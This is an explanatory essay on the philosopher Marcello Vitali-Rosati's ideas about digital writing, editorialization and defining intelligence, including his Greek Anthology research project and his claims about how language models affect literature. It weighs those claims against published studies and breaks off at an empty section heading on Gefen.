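# Marcello Vitali-Rosati on ChatGPT and Generative AI in Writing and Scholarship

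## Who Vitali-Rosati is and how he thinks about writing

Marcello Vitali-Rosati is a philosopher who works on digital technology and its effects on writing. He is a full professor in the department of French-language literatures at the Université de Montréal, where he leads the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, a group that studies digital publishing and builds software for it. Since 2022 he has often spoken and written about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He claims that LLMs continue a long history of writing tools, that humanities scholars should study them more than they use them, and that the hard scholarly work is defining concepts such as intelligence precisely. He came to these views after well over a decade in scholarly publishing, where he worked on journals, text editors and file formats.

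He trained in philosophy and literature. IGI Global's biography, *Marcello Vitali-Rosati*, lists a doctorate from Pisa and Paris IV and early books that include one starting from Emmanuel Lévinas (2003) and one starting from Maurice Merleau-Ponty (2009). The Montréal laboratory was formerly named after his Canada Research Chair in Digital Textualities, and its *Active members* page still lists him as chairholder. He also holds a chair in digital publishing at the Université de Rouen Normandie in France, which runs from 2024 to 2028 according to CÉRÉdI, the literary research centre that hosts it.

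He is also editor in chief of *Sens public*, an online journal of the humanities and social sciences that dates from 2003. In 2008, he and Gérard Wormser, then the journal's director, set up a research group in Paris on how knowledge circulates online, as Vitali-Rosati recounts in *Qu'est-ce que l'éditorialisation ?* (2016).

Vitali-Rosati had a larger part in Stylo, a text editor for humanities scholars. On 16 March 2015 he published a blog post, *An editor for academic papers*, that rejected Microsoft Word as too complicated, proprietary, unreliable in how it encodes data and badly suited to academic needs. He preferred LaTeX, a typesetting system in which the writer types commands into the text, but thought it too hard for most of his colleagues. LaTeX also lacked basic XML markup, the labels that identify each piece of a text for a program. He therefore proposed a simple editor with an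 easy way to add XML metadata, plus an existing converter, pandoc, to turn the result into every other format, and asked readers for suggestions. The laboratory's *Stylo* dates the project to 2016 and credits the design and production to his chair, so it is fair to say that he proposed such a tool and then directed the team that built it. In *Écrire les SHS en environnement numérique*, Vitali-Rosati, Sauret and colleagues (2020) still complained that tools for academic writing are few, often proprietary and seldom designed for humanities researchers.

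Vitali-Rosati, a philosopher, has spent years on a text editor because he takes the format of a text to be part of its meaning. In *Chaire d'excellence, un boost pour la recherche*, an interview published by the Université de Rouen Normandie in May 2025, he says that material choices such as the medium, format, algorithm or protocol are not neutral and help produce meaning. For example, a program cannot tell a book title from an emphatic phrase if the file records only that the words are in italics. If the file labels the words as a title, the program can tell them apart, and a library catalogue can use the label. In the same interview, he worries that one model of text, the plain string of characters, has become almost exclusive. He wants to preserve other models alongside it, such as text as a structure of variants, notes, references and links.

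He also uses the word "writing" broadly. In *Digital Architectures* (2016) he calls it the essential material of digital space, because everything on the web is written and even images and videos are code. The laboratory's description of its work extends this to people, through their profiles and database entries, and to actions such as clicking or buying a book. For his purposes, a click is like a sonnet in that both leave an inscription that other programs and people then process, though a reader can doubt that they are writing in the same sense.

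### Editorialization

Vitali-Rosati's main theoretical term is editorialization. The French term took on its digital sense in 2007, when the researcher Bruno Bachimont used it for making new documents out of indexed fragments of old ones. The following year, Vitali-Rosati and Wormser widened it to cover digital editorial activity in general. Vitali-Rosati's use differs from the English verb "to editorialize," which means to slip an opinion into a report, but he thinks a trace of that meaning survives because any way of arranging content offers a way of seeing the world.

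By March 2016, after eight years of an international seminar on editorialization, Vitali-Rosati had set out a narrow and a broad definition of the term and found fault with both. The narrow definition covers the set of technical devices, structures and practices that produce and organise content on the web. He rejects it because it treats the web as separate from the rest of life. The broad definition covers all the collective ways in which people negotiate what is real. For example, a restaurant has to appear on TripAdvisor or Google Maps to exist in digital space. He finds this definition too vague because it is hard to think of anything it excludes. His final version defines editorialization as "the set of dynamics that produce and structure digital space", and specifies that these dynamics are the interactions of individual and collective actions with a particular digital environment.

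He illustrates the definition with a journal article. In print, an author submits a text, an editorial board accepts it, two or three reviewers read it, and some staff at the publisher prepare it. One could count everyone involved. The process ends when the issue is printed, and the article does not change after that.

Online, the first steps are much the same. The journal's staff correct the text, lay it out, mark it up in HTML or XML, add metadata such as the author, title and keywords, and put it on the journal's platform. But the article does not yet have a place among other texts. In a printed issue, the editors decide which texts appear next to it and whether the cover mentions it. On the web, a search engine's ranking determines how high it appears in the results, which Vitali-Rosati compares to a bookshop's decision to put a journal in the window. Isidore, a French search platform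 for research, lists articles by their metadata, so a careless keyword added during markup can group the article with unrelated ones. Someone deposits a copy in an institutional archive, and readers cite it, comment on it and share parts of it on social media. Others may even have been involved from the start, if the author tried out the first idea on a blog and changed it after colleagues replied. The author and editor are two participants among many, and neither controls the outcome.

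Vitali-Rosati himself acknowledges that authors never controlled the bookshop window either, and that readers of print also cite and comment. He answers that the degree of control has changed. He also denies that there has been a digital revolution, because digital culture continues much older tendencies. Library catalogues, for example, already classified works in a non-linear way in the third century BC, long before hypertext. He shows the same preference for continuity over rupture in his later comments on chatbots.

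He is equally wary of the idea that technology drives culture from outside, and gives the hashtag as a counter-example. Twitter's designers had not planned for keywords. One user put a # in front of a word, others copied the habit, and the company then had to adapt its platform to what people were already doing. Editorialization therefore has technological, cultural and practical sides, which he thinks can be separated only in theory.

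Vitali-Rosati's definition of editorialization works well for the journal article, where one can list who and what does each task and find many contributors missing from the masthead. It is less convincing as a general theory. It rests on digital space, which he describes as the space in which we live, a blend of connected environments with the whole of our world. A definition based on something so broad may be vague in the same way as the broad version he rejected. His book *On Editorialization* (2018) uses the concept more specifically. According to the Institute of Network Cultures' *About the book*, he claims that digital space is material and well structured and has its own forms of authority, contrary to many people's belief that the web had levelled hierarchies and dissolved authority.

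The definition is more than six years older than ChatGPT. Applying it to a chatbot means examining the whole arrangement that produces a text: the people who wrote the training material, the company that chose it, the interface, the user's request and the later editing. This inference from the theory does not settle how much each contributes.

### *Éloge du bug* and the functional imperative

In *Éloge du bug* ("In Praise of the Bug"), an essay published on 7 May 2024, Vitali-Rosati turns to the owners of search engines and platforms. The passage in the laboratory's *Publication of the essay Éloge du bug* starts from a smartphone advertising line, "It just works". He sees behind it a wholesale delegation of political, ethical, cultural and social choices to private operators, who were quick to offer "functional solutions" for nearly everything. The blurb on the bookshop site legrandj.eu calls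 this demand that technology simply work the functional imperative. Users who get what they wanted have no occasion to ask how the tool is built, so the choices its maker built into it go undiscussed. Vitali-Rosati praises the bug because users have to look at a tool when it breaks.

Estelle Debouy, in *Elogio del bug* (2024), a review for a Uruguayan journal, gives an example from the book. A browser displays "Ã©dition" instead of the French word "édition", and the reader discovers that early character encodings had no room for French accents because English dominates computing. ASCII, the first common standard, did lack accented letters, so the point about English stands, but the garbled word appears because later standards added them in incompatible ways and the program is reading the file by the wrong one. As Debouy reads the book, freedom consists in depending as little as possible on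 the large companies' products, and it requires digital literacy, the ability to understand and choose one's digital environment. Her review is warm and objects only to the publisher's use of gender-inclusive spelling, so it does not test the argument. One weakness of the argument is that a breakdown can just as well send an impatient user to a rival product that works better. People learn from a bug only if they have the time and knowledge to investigate it, which is presumably why literacy matters so much in the book. In the laboratory's *Interview with Marcello Vitali-Rosati on Usbek & Rica*, about a conversation with a French magazine, Vitali-Rosati asks for several digital worlds and several ways of interpreting the world, rather than a virtuous replacement for the present system.

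### From LaMDA to ChatGPT and after

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. A token is often a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, during which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numerical settings so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model with only this training may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore usually train it further, on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answer is better, until it responds to requests. The basic technique was several years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.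 The release let anyone with a web browser type a request in ordinary language and get fluent prose back.

Vitali-Rosati joined the discussion slightly earlier. In the summer of 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He published conversations with it and, according to the August 2022 editorial *On Dialogue and Artificial Intelligence*, was struck by how consistent it was about what it said it wanted. Google put Lemoine on leave and denied the claim, as Curtis and Savulescu report in *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*.

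- **7 November 2022.** Building 21, a project at McGill University in Montréal, invited him to discuss AI in the humanities, with Lemoine's LaMDA interview as the text. The notice, the laboratory's *Invitation by the Building 21 Project of McGill University* (2022), places him in the debate three weeks before ChatGPT, though it is no evidence of what he thought then.
- **2024.** Besides *Éloge du bug* in May, he published a journal article on how to define intelligence, which draws on his laboratory's digital edition of the Greek Anthology, and gave his university an interview about authors and literature.
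- **27 November 2024.** He posted *Scientific rationality, human fuzziness, and trendy corporate logic* (2024) on his blog, in preparation for a workshop on AI. It contains his case against using chatbots in research.
- **July 2025.** For a conference at Sorbonne Université, the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities announced a paper with the title "Les êtres humains peuvent-ils penser ?" ("Can human beings think?"), which turns round Alan Turing's question about machines.
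- **March and April 2026.** The calendar of the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities has a public conversation on 31 March with the philosopher Anne Alombert, about Alombert's book on artificial stupidity, and a talk on 13 April, "From Answers to Models", which returns to the Greek Anthology.
- **29 June 2026.** The abstract for a lecture at Rouen, in the laboratory's *The Obsolescence of the Human?* (2026), asks whether AI is the latest "narcissistic wound" to humankind after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, since human beings may no longer stand at the centre of their own language. He adds that enthusiasts and enemies of the machine both overlook the human activity behind the chatbot, including unpaid labour, and the immense profits that go with it.

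## The 2024 article on defining intelligence

Vitali-Rosati (2024) asks scholars to stop debating whether machines are intelligent and to work out what they mean by intelligence. His article, *De l'intelligence artificielle aux modèles de définition de l'intelligence* (roughly, "From artificial intelligence to models for defining intelligence"), appeared on 15 April 2024 in *Sens public*, the journal he edits. By a model of definition he means a precise, unambiguous account of a concept, written so that a computer can apply it. He thinks a concept can have many such definitions and that none is the only right one.

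He had the idea at least a year earlier. The abstract of a March 2023 talk proposes to take AI "in the opposite direction" (Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities, *From Artificial Intelligence to Intelligence Definition Models*, 2023). Researchers would use algorithms to build formal models of what people mean by "human", rather than to take over human tasks.

### The label and the talk of revolution

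The article starts with the phrase "artificial intelligence", which Vitali-Rosati finds hopelessly vague. People apply it to language models, to software that works on structured data, and to expert systems, which follow rules written by specialists. He asks what a neural network that recognises handwritten digits has to do with ChatGPT. He also doubts that grouping GPT with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for finding the topics in a set of documents, will help anyone understand it. According to an essay in the online magazine La Vie des idées (2025), the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem had already listed the phrase with "conscious machine" among metaphors that began as scientists' legitimate working models and then became public commonplaces.

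The complaint is fair, but the digit recogniser is a poor example. Both it and ChatGPT are neural networks that learn by adjusting numerical settings to reduce their errors, so they have more in common with each other than with an expert system.

He also objects to the word "revolution". He says today's arguments about AI already appear in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He grants that computing power has grown enormously and that the transformer, the design behind GPT, is recent. (He dates it to 2015, though the paper he cites for it is from 2017.) But probabilistic methods using neural networks go back at least to the 1960s, and Gauss was already using linear regression in the early nineteenth century.

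Others do see a break. According to a review in La Vie des idées (2026), one book places LLMs within a wider "change of paradigm", in which engineers went from translating known solutions into explicit rules to designing systems that adjust their own parameters. Vitali-Rosati describes the same change later in his article, and credits it with success in ordinary language, where the expert systems of the 1980s had failed. His argument is therefore well supported on the age of the mathematics and of the public debate, but weaker on results, since old mathematics can produce a sudden change in what machines do. It is also a little odd that he opens an article against the rhetoric of revolution by promising "a sort of Copernican revolution" in the study of AI.

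### Tesler's remark

Larry Tesler was a computer scientist who worked at Xerox PARC and then for many years at Apple. Hofstadter credited him with the saying "Artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet" and called it Tesler's theorem. In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler gives a different wording, from around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The popular version treats human intelligence as a fixed target for machines. Programmers write a program that plays chess, notice that it has no intuition, and conclude that real AI is still some way off. In Tesler's own version, people keep redefining human intelligence as machines advance. Once a machine plays chess, they decide that intelligence must be something else, perhaps the ability to speak a natural language. When a machine manages that too, they redefine intelligence as having intentions, and then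 as having feelings. Tesler explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

For Vitali-Rosati, getting a machine to meet a fixed definition of intelligence would be a job for engineers. But if people keep changing the definition, someone should ask what they mean by the word and why they change it, and he thinks that is a job for the humanities. He thinks they change it because they wish to feel superior. He points out that men have defined what is essentially human against animals, women, other peoples and automata, and now against computers.

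Vitali-Rosati overstates the contrast between the two versions. He says Tesler's wording seems the complete opposite of the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. But Tesler presents the wording as his formulation of that effect, and Vitali-Rosati uses "AI effect" in Tesler's sense a few pages later. The two versions are also compatible, because if intelligence is whatever machines have not done, no machine will ever count as intelligent.

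People sometimes change the definition of intelligence for good reason rather than out of vanity. Before strong chess programs existed, it was reasonable to believe that playing chess well required general reasoning. Programs then won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and people learned that chess was a worse test of intelligence than they had thought. Changing the definition becomes a problem when someone never says what would satisfy it.

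### "A machine will never do that"

Alan Turing described this habit in 1950. He listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream, and remarked that people seldom gave reasons for these claims. He suspected that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen.

Vitali-Rosati turns this into two objections. The first, which is Turing's own, is that ChatGPT's inability to enjoy strawberries would not prove that no machine could, since somebody might build a computational model of that pleasure. The second is that people who say "a machine will never do that" rarely define "that", so nobody could tell whether a machine had done it.

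His main example is truth. Critics complain that an LLM cannot tell what is true, and he answers that its designers built it to handle language and did not give it a notion of truth. (Whether such models come to represent truth anyway is a separate question.) A national library's catalogue is a much simpler program, yet it will return a correct list of Proust's books, so the failing belongs to one kind of model and not to machines in general.

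The example is enough to make that point. But he goes further and writes that such algorithms "know the truth", which is imprecise. The list is correct because librarians checked the entries. Had he applied his own theory of editorialization, which covers everyone who helps to produce a text, he would have mentioned them.

He also makes the first of these two errors, judging a changing product by one version of it. Later in the article he writes that ChatGPT cannot apply formal rules or query a database for Proust's books. That was a fair description of a language model working alone, but by April 2024 paying users could already have ChatGPT run code and search the web, and developers now routinely connect chatbots to databases.

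### Searle's Chinese room

He blames the second error, the undefined "that", chiefly on the American philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out other shapes, which form answers as good as a native speaker's. The person has syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols, but still doesn't understand what the symbols mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

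Vitali-Rosati replies that Searle contrasts syntax with meaning but defines only syntax, which he describes exactly, with its rules and tables of correspondence. For meaning, Searle relies on the reader's own feeling of understanding something, and meaning ends up as whatever syntax is not.

Language models, by contrast, come with a definition of meaning, in which a word's meaning is its relation to all the other words in the vocabulary, as measured in a large body of text. Vitali-Rosati calls this very structuralist, after the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that the elements of a language get their meaning from their relations to one another. A program can calculate these relations and store them as lists of numbers. He claims only that the definition is clear and formal, not that it is right. His proof is that a program built on it can pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges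 written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He takes it for granted that ChatGPT passes easily.

Searle could reasonably reply that people can recognise a difference before they can define it, as they told water from other clear liquids long before chemistry. A reader who knows English but no Chinese clearly understands one language and not the other, and his argument depends only on that contrast. The structuralist definition does not help the person in the room either. With enough time and paper, that person could calculate all the relations between every pair of Chinese words and still not know which one means "rice". Searle would call this more syntax. His 1980 paper also contains a positive notion, intentionality, by which he means that mental states such as beliefs are about things in the world. This goes further than "whatever syntax is not", although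 it is not a formal definition.

Vitali-Rosati concedes part of this, saying that passing the Turing test does not affect Searle's argument, because Searle denies that meaning is a matter of behaviour. Yet on the next page he concludes that the argument fails because it has no precise concept of meaning. He shows only that Searle gives no test for deciding disputed cases, so the argument cannot settle whether a particular new machine understands. Following rules for symbols may still not be enough for understanding.

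Vitali-Rosati then applies his method to ChatGPT and asks what definition of intelligence its makers have in effect built. His rough version is the ability to follow any series of words with another likely series, giving more weight to the important words (a mechanism called attention) and respecting the expectations and linguistic manners of a Western public. This definition leaves out truth, verification and logical argument, among other things. He compares the result to bar-room talk and says that a proper definition would need a study of its own. One problem is that he mostly describes what the developers trained the model to do, and a program may need further abilities to do that well; for instance, being able to add helps it predict the number at the end of a sum.

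### Variations in the Greek Anthology

In the second half of the article he tries the method on a smaller concept, variation in the Palatine Anthology. This collection of about four thousand epigrams, the core of the Greek Anthology, was compiled by Byzantine scholars in the tenth century. Its more than one hundred authors wrote between the sixth century BC and the tenth century AD. An epigram was originally a short poem for inscription on an object, a wall or a tomb, and later became a literary genre. Poets liked to show their skill by rewriting a predecessor's epigram, and scholars call the result a variation. The classicist Sonya Tarán counted 120 groups of variations.

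One group starts with a poem by Leonidas of Tarentum, from the fourth or third century BC (book 6, number 13). Three brothers dedicate their nets to the god Pan: Pigres the net he uses for birds, Damis the one for four-footed animals and Kleitor the one for fish. The poet asks Pan to send each of them a good catch in return. Some eight centuries later, Julian the Egyptian wrote what is clearly a variation on this poem (6.12), keeping the brothers, their names and the request but changing the wording.

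In another poem, attributed to Lucian (6.17), three courtesans dedicate "toys" to Aphrodite, each from the earnings of her own sexual speciality, and the poet asks the goddess to send each of them more business. The poem is an obvious parody of Leonidas, and its first line in Greek copies the sentence pattern of his and changes the nouns. But the brothers, the nets and Pan are gone, so a program that looked for shared names would miss the parody, though it would find Julian's poem. Comparing sentence patterns instead might well find the parody but miss Julian's poem. The Latinist Pierre Laurens distinguishes three types of variation for this reason, and Vitali-Rosati expects to need at least one definition for each type.

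His project, Intelligence artificielle littéraire ("Literary Artificial Intelligence", or IAL), began in 2022 with a Canadian federal research grant. Team members read the epigrams, list those they consider variations and label them by type. At the same time, they define "variation" and turn the definition into an algorithm. If the algorithm finds the poems on the list, Vitali-Rosati considers the definition good.

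Other researchers had already used algorithms to search for parallels in Greek texts. One technique places words with similar uses close together in a space, then adds up how far the words of one text would have to move to match those of another. Vitali-Rosati calls the results quite interesting, but he does not want a tool that saves classicists time. He says his own method loses time, as basic research does. He expects the definition to change as the team goes back and forth between the poems, literary theory and the code.

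The article describes work in progress and reports no results. *Le projet Intelligence artificielle littéraire (IAL)* (Audin, Verstraete and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper from the same year, reports preliminary results from the first experiments. These applied a vector space model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that a program can measure how alike two texts are, to a French translation of book 6. Starting with a translation is risky because the translator can hide what the poets did. For example, Leonidas and the parodist use the same Greek verb for "dedicated", but the French edition that Vitali-Rosati quotes has "ont consacré" in one poem and "offrent" in the other.

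By January 2025 the team had moved on to tools for Greek. At a session with Marianne Reboul of the ENS de Lyon, it tested a language model trained on Ancient Greek, a program that matches corresponding passages across languages and another that reduces words to their dictionary forms. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *IAL Workshop with Marianne Reboul* (2025) lists three problems discussed there. A variation may concern only part of an epigram. The team needs a formal way to tell a variation from a topos, a stock theme that many poets use without copying one another. It also has to decide how similar two poems must be for the similarity to be meaningful. These problems are the most useful product of the project so far, because a programmer has to settle questions that someone reading the whole Anthology can leave open.

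The team presented a poster on the project in Lisbon in July 2025. Vitali-Rosati returned to it on 13 April 2026 in "From Answers to Models", a talk at a Montréal workshop on AI and the digital humanities. *Answers to Models* (2026), the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' announcement of the talk, lists the IAL project as the topic and includes no findings. The talk's title fits the 2024 proposal that an algorithm's value lies in the definition it makes explicit, not in the answers it gives.

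### Whether a definition that a computer can apply is a good one

Vitali-Rosati calls a definition good if it is clear, formal and unambiguous, and bad if it is vague and ideological. A definition that a computer can apply meets this standard almost automatically, but it can still be useless. If someone defined a variation as any poem with the same number of lines as an earlier one, a computer could apply the definition without ambiguity, but it would be no use to anyone. A definition also has to fit the cases that competent readers recognise, and the team uses its philologists' list to check this. The check brings back the human judgement that he had found too vague to measure a machine by. He would answer that the readers revise their judgements as they go, which is reasonable, but a team that can change both the list and the definition can also make the two agree too easily.

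The test is too easy to pass. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities describes the goal on its project page as an algorithm that identifies "without fail" all the variations already on the list, and that would thereby "understand" the concept (the laboratory's quotation marks). A program that called every pair of poems a variation would pass, as would one that had simply stored the list. A serious test would also count false matches and use poems that the team had set aside while writing the definition.

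The project needs definitions that a classicist can read and disagree with, such as a rule about names, gods and gifts, although these are much harder to write. If a neural language model does the sorting instead, a computer can apply the result exactly, but the "definition" is spread over millions of numbers and nobody learns from it what a variation is.

There may be no clear boundary between poems that are similar and poems that are not. *Verse, Variation, and Meaning* (2026) presents verses from Byzantine book epigrams, short poems that accompany the text in manuscripts. Annotators compared pairs of these verses and graded their similarity. A formal definition can use degrees, but then researchers must decide where to draw any line between variation and non-variation. The programme of an April 2026 conference in Nice, at which Vitali-Rosati was due to speak, included a related warning.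 It appears on the calendar of the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities and says that algorithms which model a formal definition of creativity sometimes reduce it to computational logic.

Vitali-Rosati's favourite example of a good definition is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which defines consciousness, roughly, by how much information a system holds as a whole beyond what its parts hold separately. He admires its precision and reports Tononi's preliminary conclusion that complex neural networks are less conscious than some simpler technologies. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that, by the theory's own measure, a suitably wired array of simple logic gates that does nothing interesting would be more conscious than a person. Many readers took that as a reason to reject the theory. Aaronson could work this out only because Tononi's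 definition is formal, which counts in favour of Vitali-Rosati's method, but the definition may still be wrong.

It is less clear that scholars have to choose, as he suggests, between defining a concept and building a useful tool. To build a program that helps find reused material in Ancient Greek texts, D'Angelo, Taddei and Lenci (2025) started from the literary theorist Gérard Genette's definition of intertextuality, in particular allusion, its less literal form. Conversely, *Loci Similes* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding parallel passages in Latin literature, argues that an analysis of how the references cluster, from explicit quotation to faint echo, can help refine the definition of intertextuality.

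## The 2024 interview on authors and literature

In an interview that the Université de Montréal (2024) published on 16 September, Vitali-Rosati says that LLMs continue literary practices like those of the Greek Anthology's poets, who reworked one another's epigrams. He also says that any technical writing tool has a major impact on what people can write and think, yet he does not expect LLMs to have "a real impact on literature". The article mixes his words with a university writer's paraphrase, so it is not always clear how strongly he would put a point himself.

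### Quills, cards and Microsoft Word

His examples of the power of tools predate computers. Gustave Flaubert chose and sharpened his own quills, and said he could not write unless they were trimmed exactly as he wanted. The poet Paul Valéry prepared his texts with colour-coded cards, notebooks of particular sizes and different pens. Vitali-Rosati calls the grain of the paper and the colour of the ink "the stuff of writing" and says they affect the result.

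The Flaubert story shows only that he was particular about his quills, since nobody can identify a sentence in *Madame Bovary* that a blunter quill would have changed. Valéry's cards are a better example, because a writer rearranging cards may put together two notes that would have been pages apart in a bound notebook.

Vitali-Rosati believes Microsoft Word has affected literature even more deeply than LLMs have, according to the university writer's paraphrase. Writers used to have their own notebooks, pens and paper, and now "everyone is in the same digital environment". He also thinks Word forces literary writing into formats made for managing office documents.

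Vitali-Rosati gives no example of a novel that Word changed, and he had been campaigning against the program since at least 2015. "Everyone" is also too strong, since some novelists use other software or write by hand. He is right that a single program used by millions of people can have an influence that they stop noticing. But Word mostly affects how a writer arranges and revises a text, whereas an LLM can write the sentences. Comparing the two is also becoming harder because Microsoft has built an LLM assistant into Word.

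### Borges, pastiche and smooth prose

To show that LLMs are not revolutionary, Vitali-Rosati cites Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel", in which literature comes from something close to an algorithm. Borges's library holds every possible 410-page book in an alphabet of 25 symbols, so it contains every masterpiece that fits. But almost all the books are gibberish, and the librarians spend their lives looking for one that makes sense. An LLM, by contrast, gives almost every string of letters a negligible probability and produces readable prose at once.

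His other precedents (plagiarism, pastiche and retelling) are closer to what a chatbot does. A writer of pastiche adopts another author's habits to write new sentences. One difference is that the writer knows who is being imitated and usually wants readers to know too, while a chatbot's user generally cannot tell which authors' work a paragraph draws on.

Vitali-Rosati is more critical of the prose chatbots produce. "What's problematic is the slickness of these algorithms," he says, and he blames a worldview that values usefulness and productivity. The functional imperative here extends to style, since a chatbot that meets its users' expectations gives them pleasant, well-organised text. He says that literature looks for "points of friction", and that the ability to find them distinguishes works of literary merit from lesser ones.

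### Tournier's experiment

Vitali-Rosati prefers writers who push a chatbot to its limits over those who use it to save time. His example is the French playwright and poet Milène Tournier. She asked ChatGPT for 27 definitions of "muraille de Chine", which can mean the Great Wall of China or, more generally, a Chinese wall. She then told it to shorten the definitions repeatedly until only "wall" was left. He takes this to show "the dilemmas of the algorithm and the limitations of language itself".

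The result reflects how definitions are built more than how the algorithm works. A traditional definition gives a general class and then the features that distinguish the thing from the rest of that class. The Great Wall, for instance, is a wall that Chinese dynasties built against invaders from the north. Anyone who has to keep shortening such a definition will lose the details first and end with the class. A human editor with the same instructions would probably also have arrived at "wall". Finding a limit peculiar to ChatGPT would require giving the task to people and to other programs, several times each, and comparing the intermediate steps.

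A poem does not have to be a controlled experiment, and this one works well as a demonstration that a definition can become so short that it fits every wall. It differs from the breakdowns that Vitali-Rosati praises in *Éloge du bug* because ChatGPT did not malfunction. Tournier chose instructions that would make the result useless, and ChatGPT followed each one. She also chose the phrase, the number of definitions and when to stop, so she can reasonably claim to be the author although ChatGPT produced the words.

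### Who decides what a generated text contains

Vitali-Rosati had doubts about the idea of the author long before chatbots. In his 2014 chapter *Digital Paratext. Editorialization and the very death of the author*, he treats the idea as an answer to practical needs that arose when the new print trade was looking for an economic model. He also asks why people are still so attached to it after Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault criticised it in the 1960s and 1970s.

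Vitali-Rosati does not call text generation an editorial process in the interview. This report applies his concept of editorialization to a hypothetical case in which someone asks a chatbot for a 300-word story about a lighthouse keeper and sends the story to an online magazine.

The company that develops the model makes the first decisions when it collects the training texts and filters out what it considers unsuitable. Most of the people who wrote those texts had no say in this. The literary scholar Alexandre Gefen describes them as having fed GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in spite of themselves (Gefen 2024, in *Machines à écrire*, published in Vitali-Rosati's journal *Sens public*). The mix of texts affects what kind of keeper the model is likely to write about, including details such as the name and the weather.

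During further training, the company sets rules for good answers, and paid workers or other programs rate answers by those rules. In an interview with Estelle Spoto, Gefen says that ChatGPT had been programmed to avoid hatred, violence and sex, and that a novel without them would be rather bland. Chatbots now write a fair amount of violent fiction on request, so the blandness he noticed came partly from a choice the company could later change.

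The company also designs the interface, so it can add instructions that the user never sees, set how predictable the word choice is and limit the length of the reply. Vitali-Rosati complains in his November 2024 blog post that such applications are proprietary and completely opaque, even when researchers know something about the model inside. If the lighthouse story ends happily, its reader cannot tell whether the ending came from the training or from a hidden instruction.

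The user decides something by writing the prompt, but a request for "a story about a lighthouse keeper" leaves the plot, tone and ending to the program. The user can make some of these decisions with a longer prompt, and more of them by asking for ten versions, keeping one and rewriting its last paragraph. In *The language of the digital air*, Colella examines books written with AI whose human contributors appear as prompters, editors or curators. These books include David Jhave Johnston's poetry project *ReRites* (2019).

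Then the magazine's editor accepts or rejects the story, and search engines and social media affect who finds it. For this stage, the essay *La mort de l'auteur n'aura pas lieu à l'ère de l'IA* ("The death of the author will not take place in the age of AI") proposes that the author is the person who takes responsibility for every word of the text they sign, whatever tools they used. This rule settles who is to blame if the story libels a real lighthouse keeper, but not who chose the words, since people can take responsibility for a text without having written any of it.

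The developer therefore makes most of the decisions before the user types anything, but the user can still discard the result. The concept of editorialization is useful here because it includes people whom a byline leaves out. It is also wrong to treat editorialization as roughly another name for self-publishing, as *La renaissance de l’auteur (en ligne), de Balzac à François Bon* does. Someone who publishes a chatbot's story on a personal site doesn't need a publisher, but still depends on the company behind the chatbot. The concept cannot measure how much each participant contributes, which would require changing one step and keeping the others the same.

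### "No real impact" and the evidence on sameness

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He tested the effect of further training. They had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than essays written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This supports Vitali-Rosati's suspicion that smooth prose comes from making the product useful. It also suggests that InstructGPT made the essays more alike by adding words, which a quill cannot do.

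Later experiments found a similar effect. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Only some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Indian participants kept about 25% of the suggestions and Americans about 19%. With the suggestions, the two groups wrote more alike, mostly because the Indian texts moved towards American ways of writing.

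In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT divided 54 people into three equal groups. One group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with neither. The ChatGPT group's essays on a given topic differed less from one another than the other groups' essays did.

Vitali-Rosati's statement that LLMs will have no real impact is hard to reconcile with these results, and even harder to reconcile with his view that every writing tool has a major impact. He partly explains this by saying that the literary market will change, and perhaps the way people write, but that the effect "won't be of a different order" from that of other writing devices. An LLM will alter a person's writing as a spell checker, Word or a well-cut quill would. On this reading, "no real impact" means no unusual impact, and he doesn't contradict himself. But his conclusion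 is then badly worded, because he thinks all writing tools, including LLMs, have a major impact.

None of these experiments shows whether the effect is similar in size. The people who wrote without AI also used computers, so the experiments measured what a language model adds to ordinary typing, not how typing in the same program had already affected everyone. To test the claim about Word, researchers would also need to compare handwritten and word-processed texts. Short essays by volunteers are also poor evidence about novelists, who have months to work and good reason to reject sentences that sound like everyone else's.

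He could also mean that writing will change but literature will not, because literature consists of the texts that resist the norm. His prediction would then be very hard to disprove, because any prose that came to sound like the rest would not count as literature. He criticises people who redefine intelligence whenever a machine acquires an ability, and defining literature as whatever the machine's prose lacks is open to the same criticism. To avoid it, he would need to say in advance what sort of friction he means, and accept the result if a program produced it.

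### Gefen on what literature is

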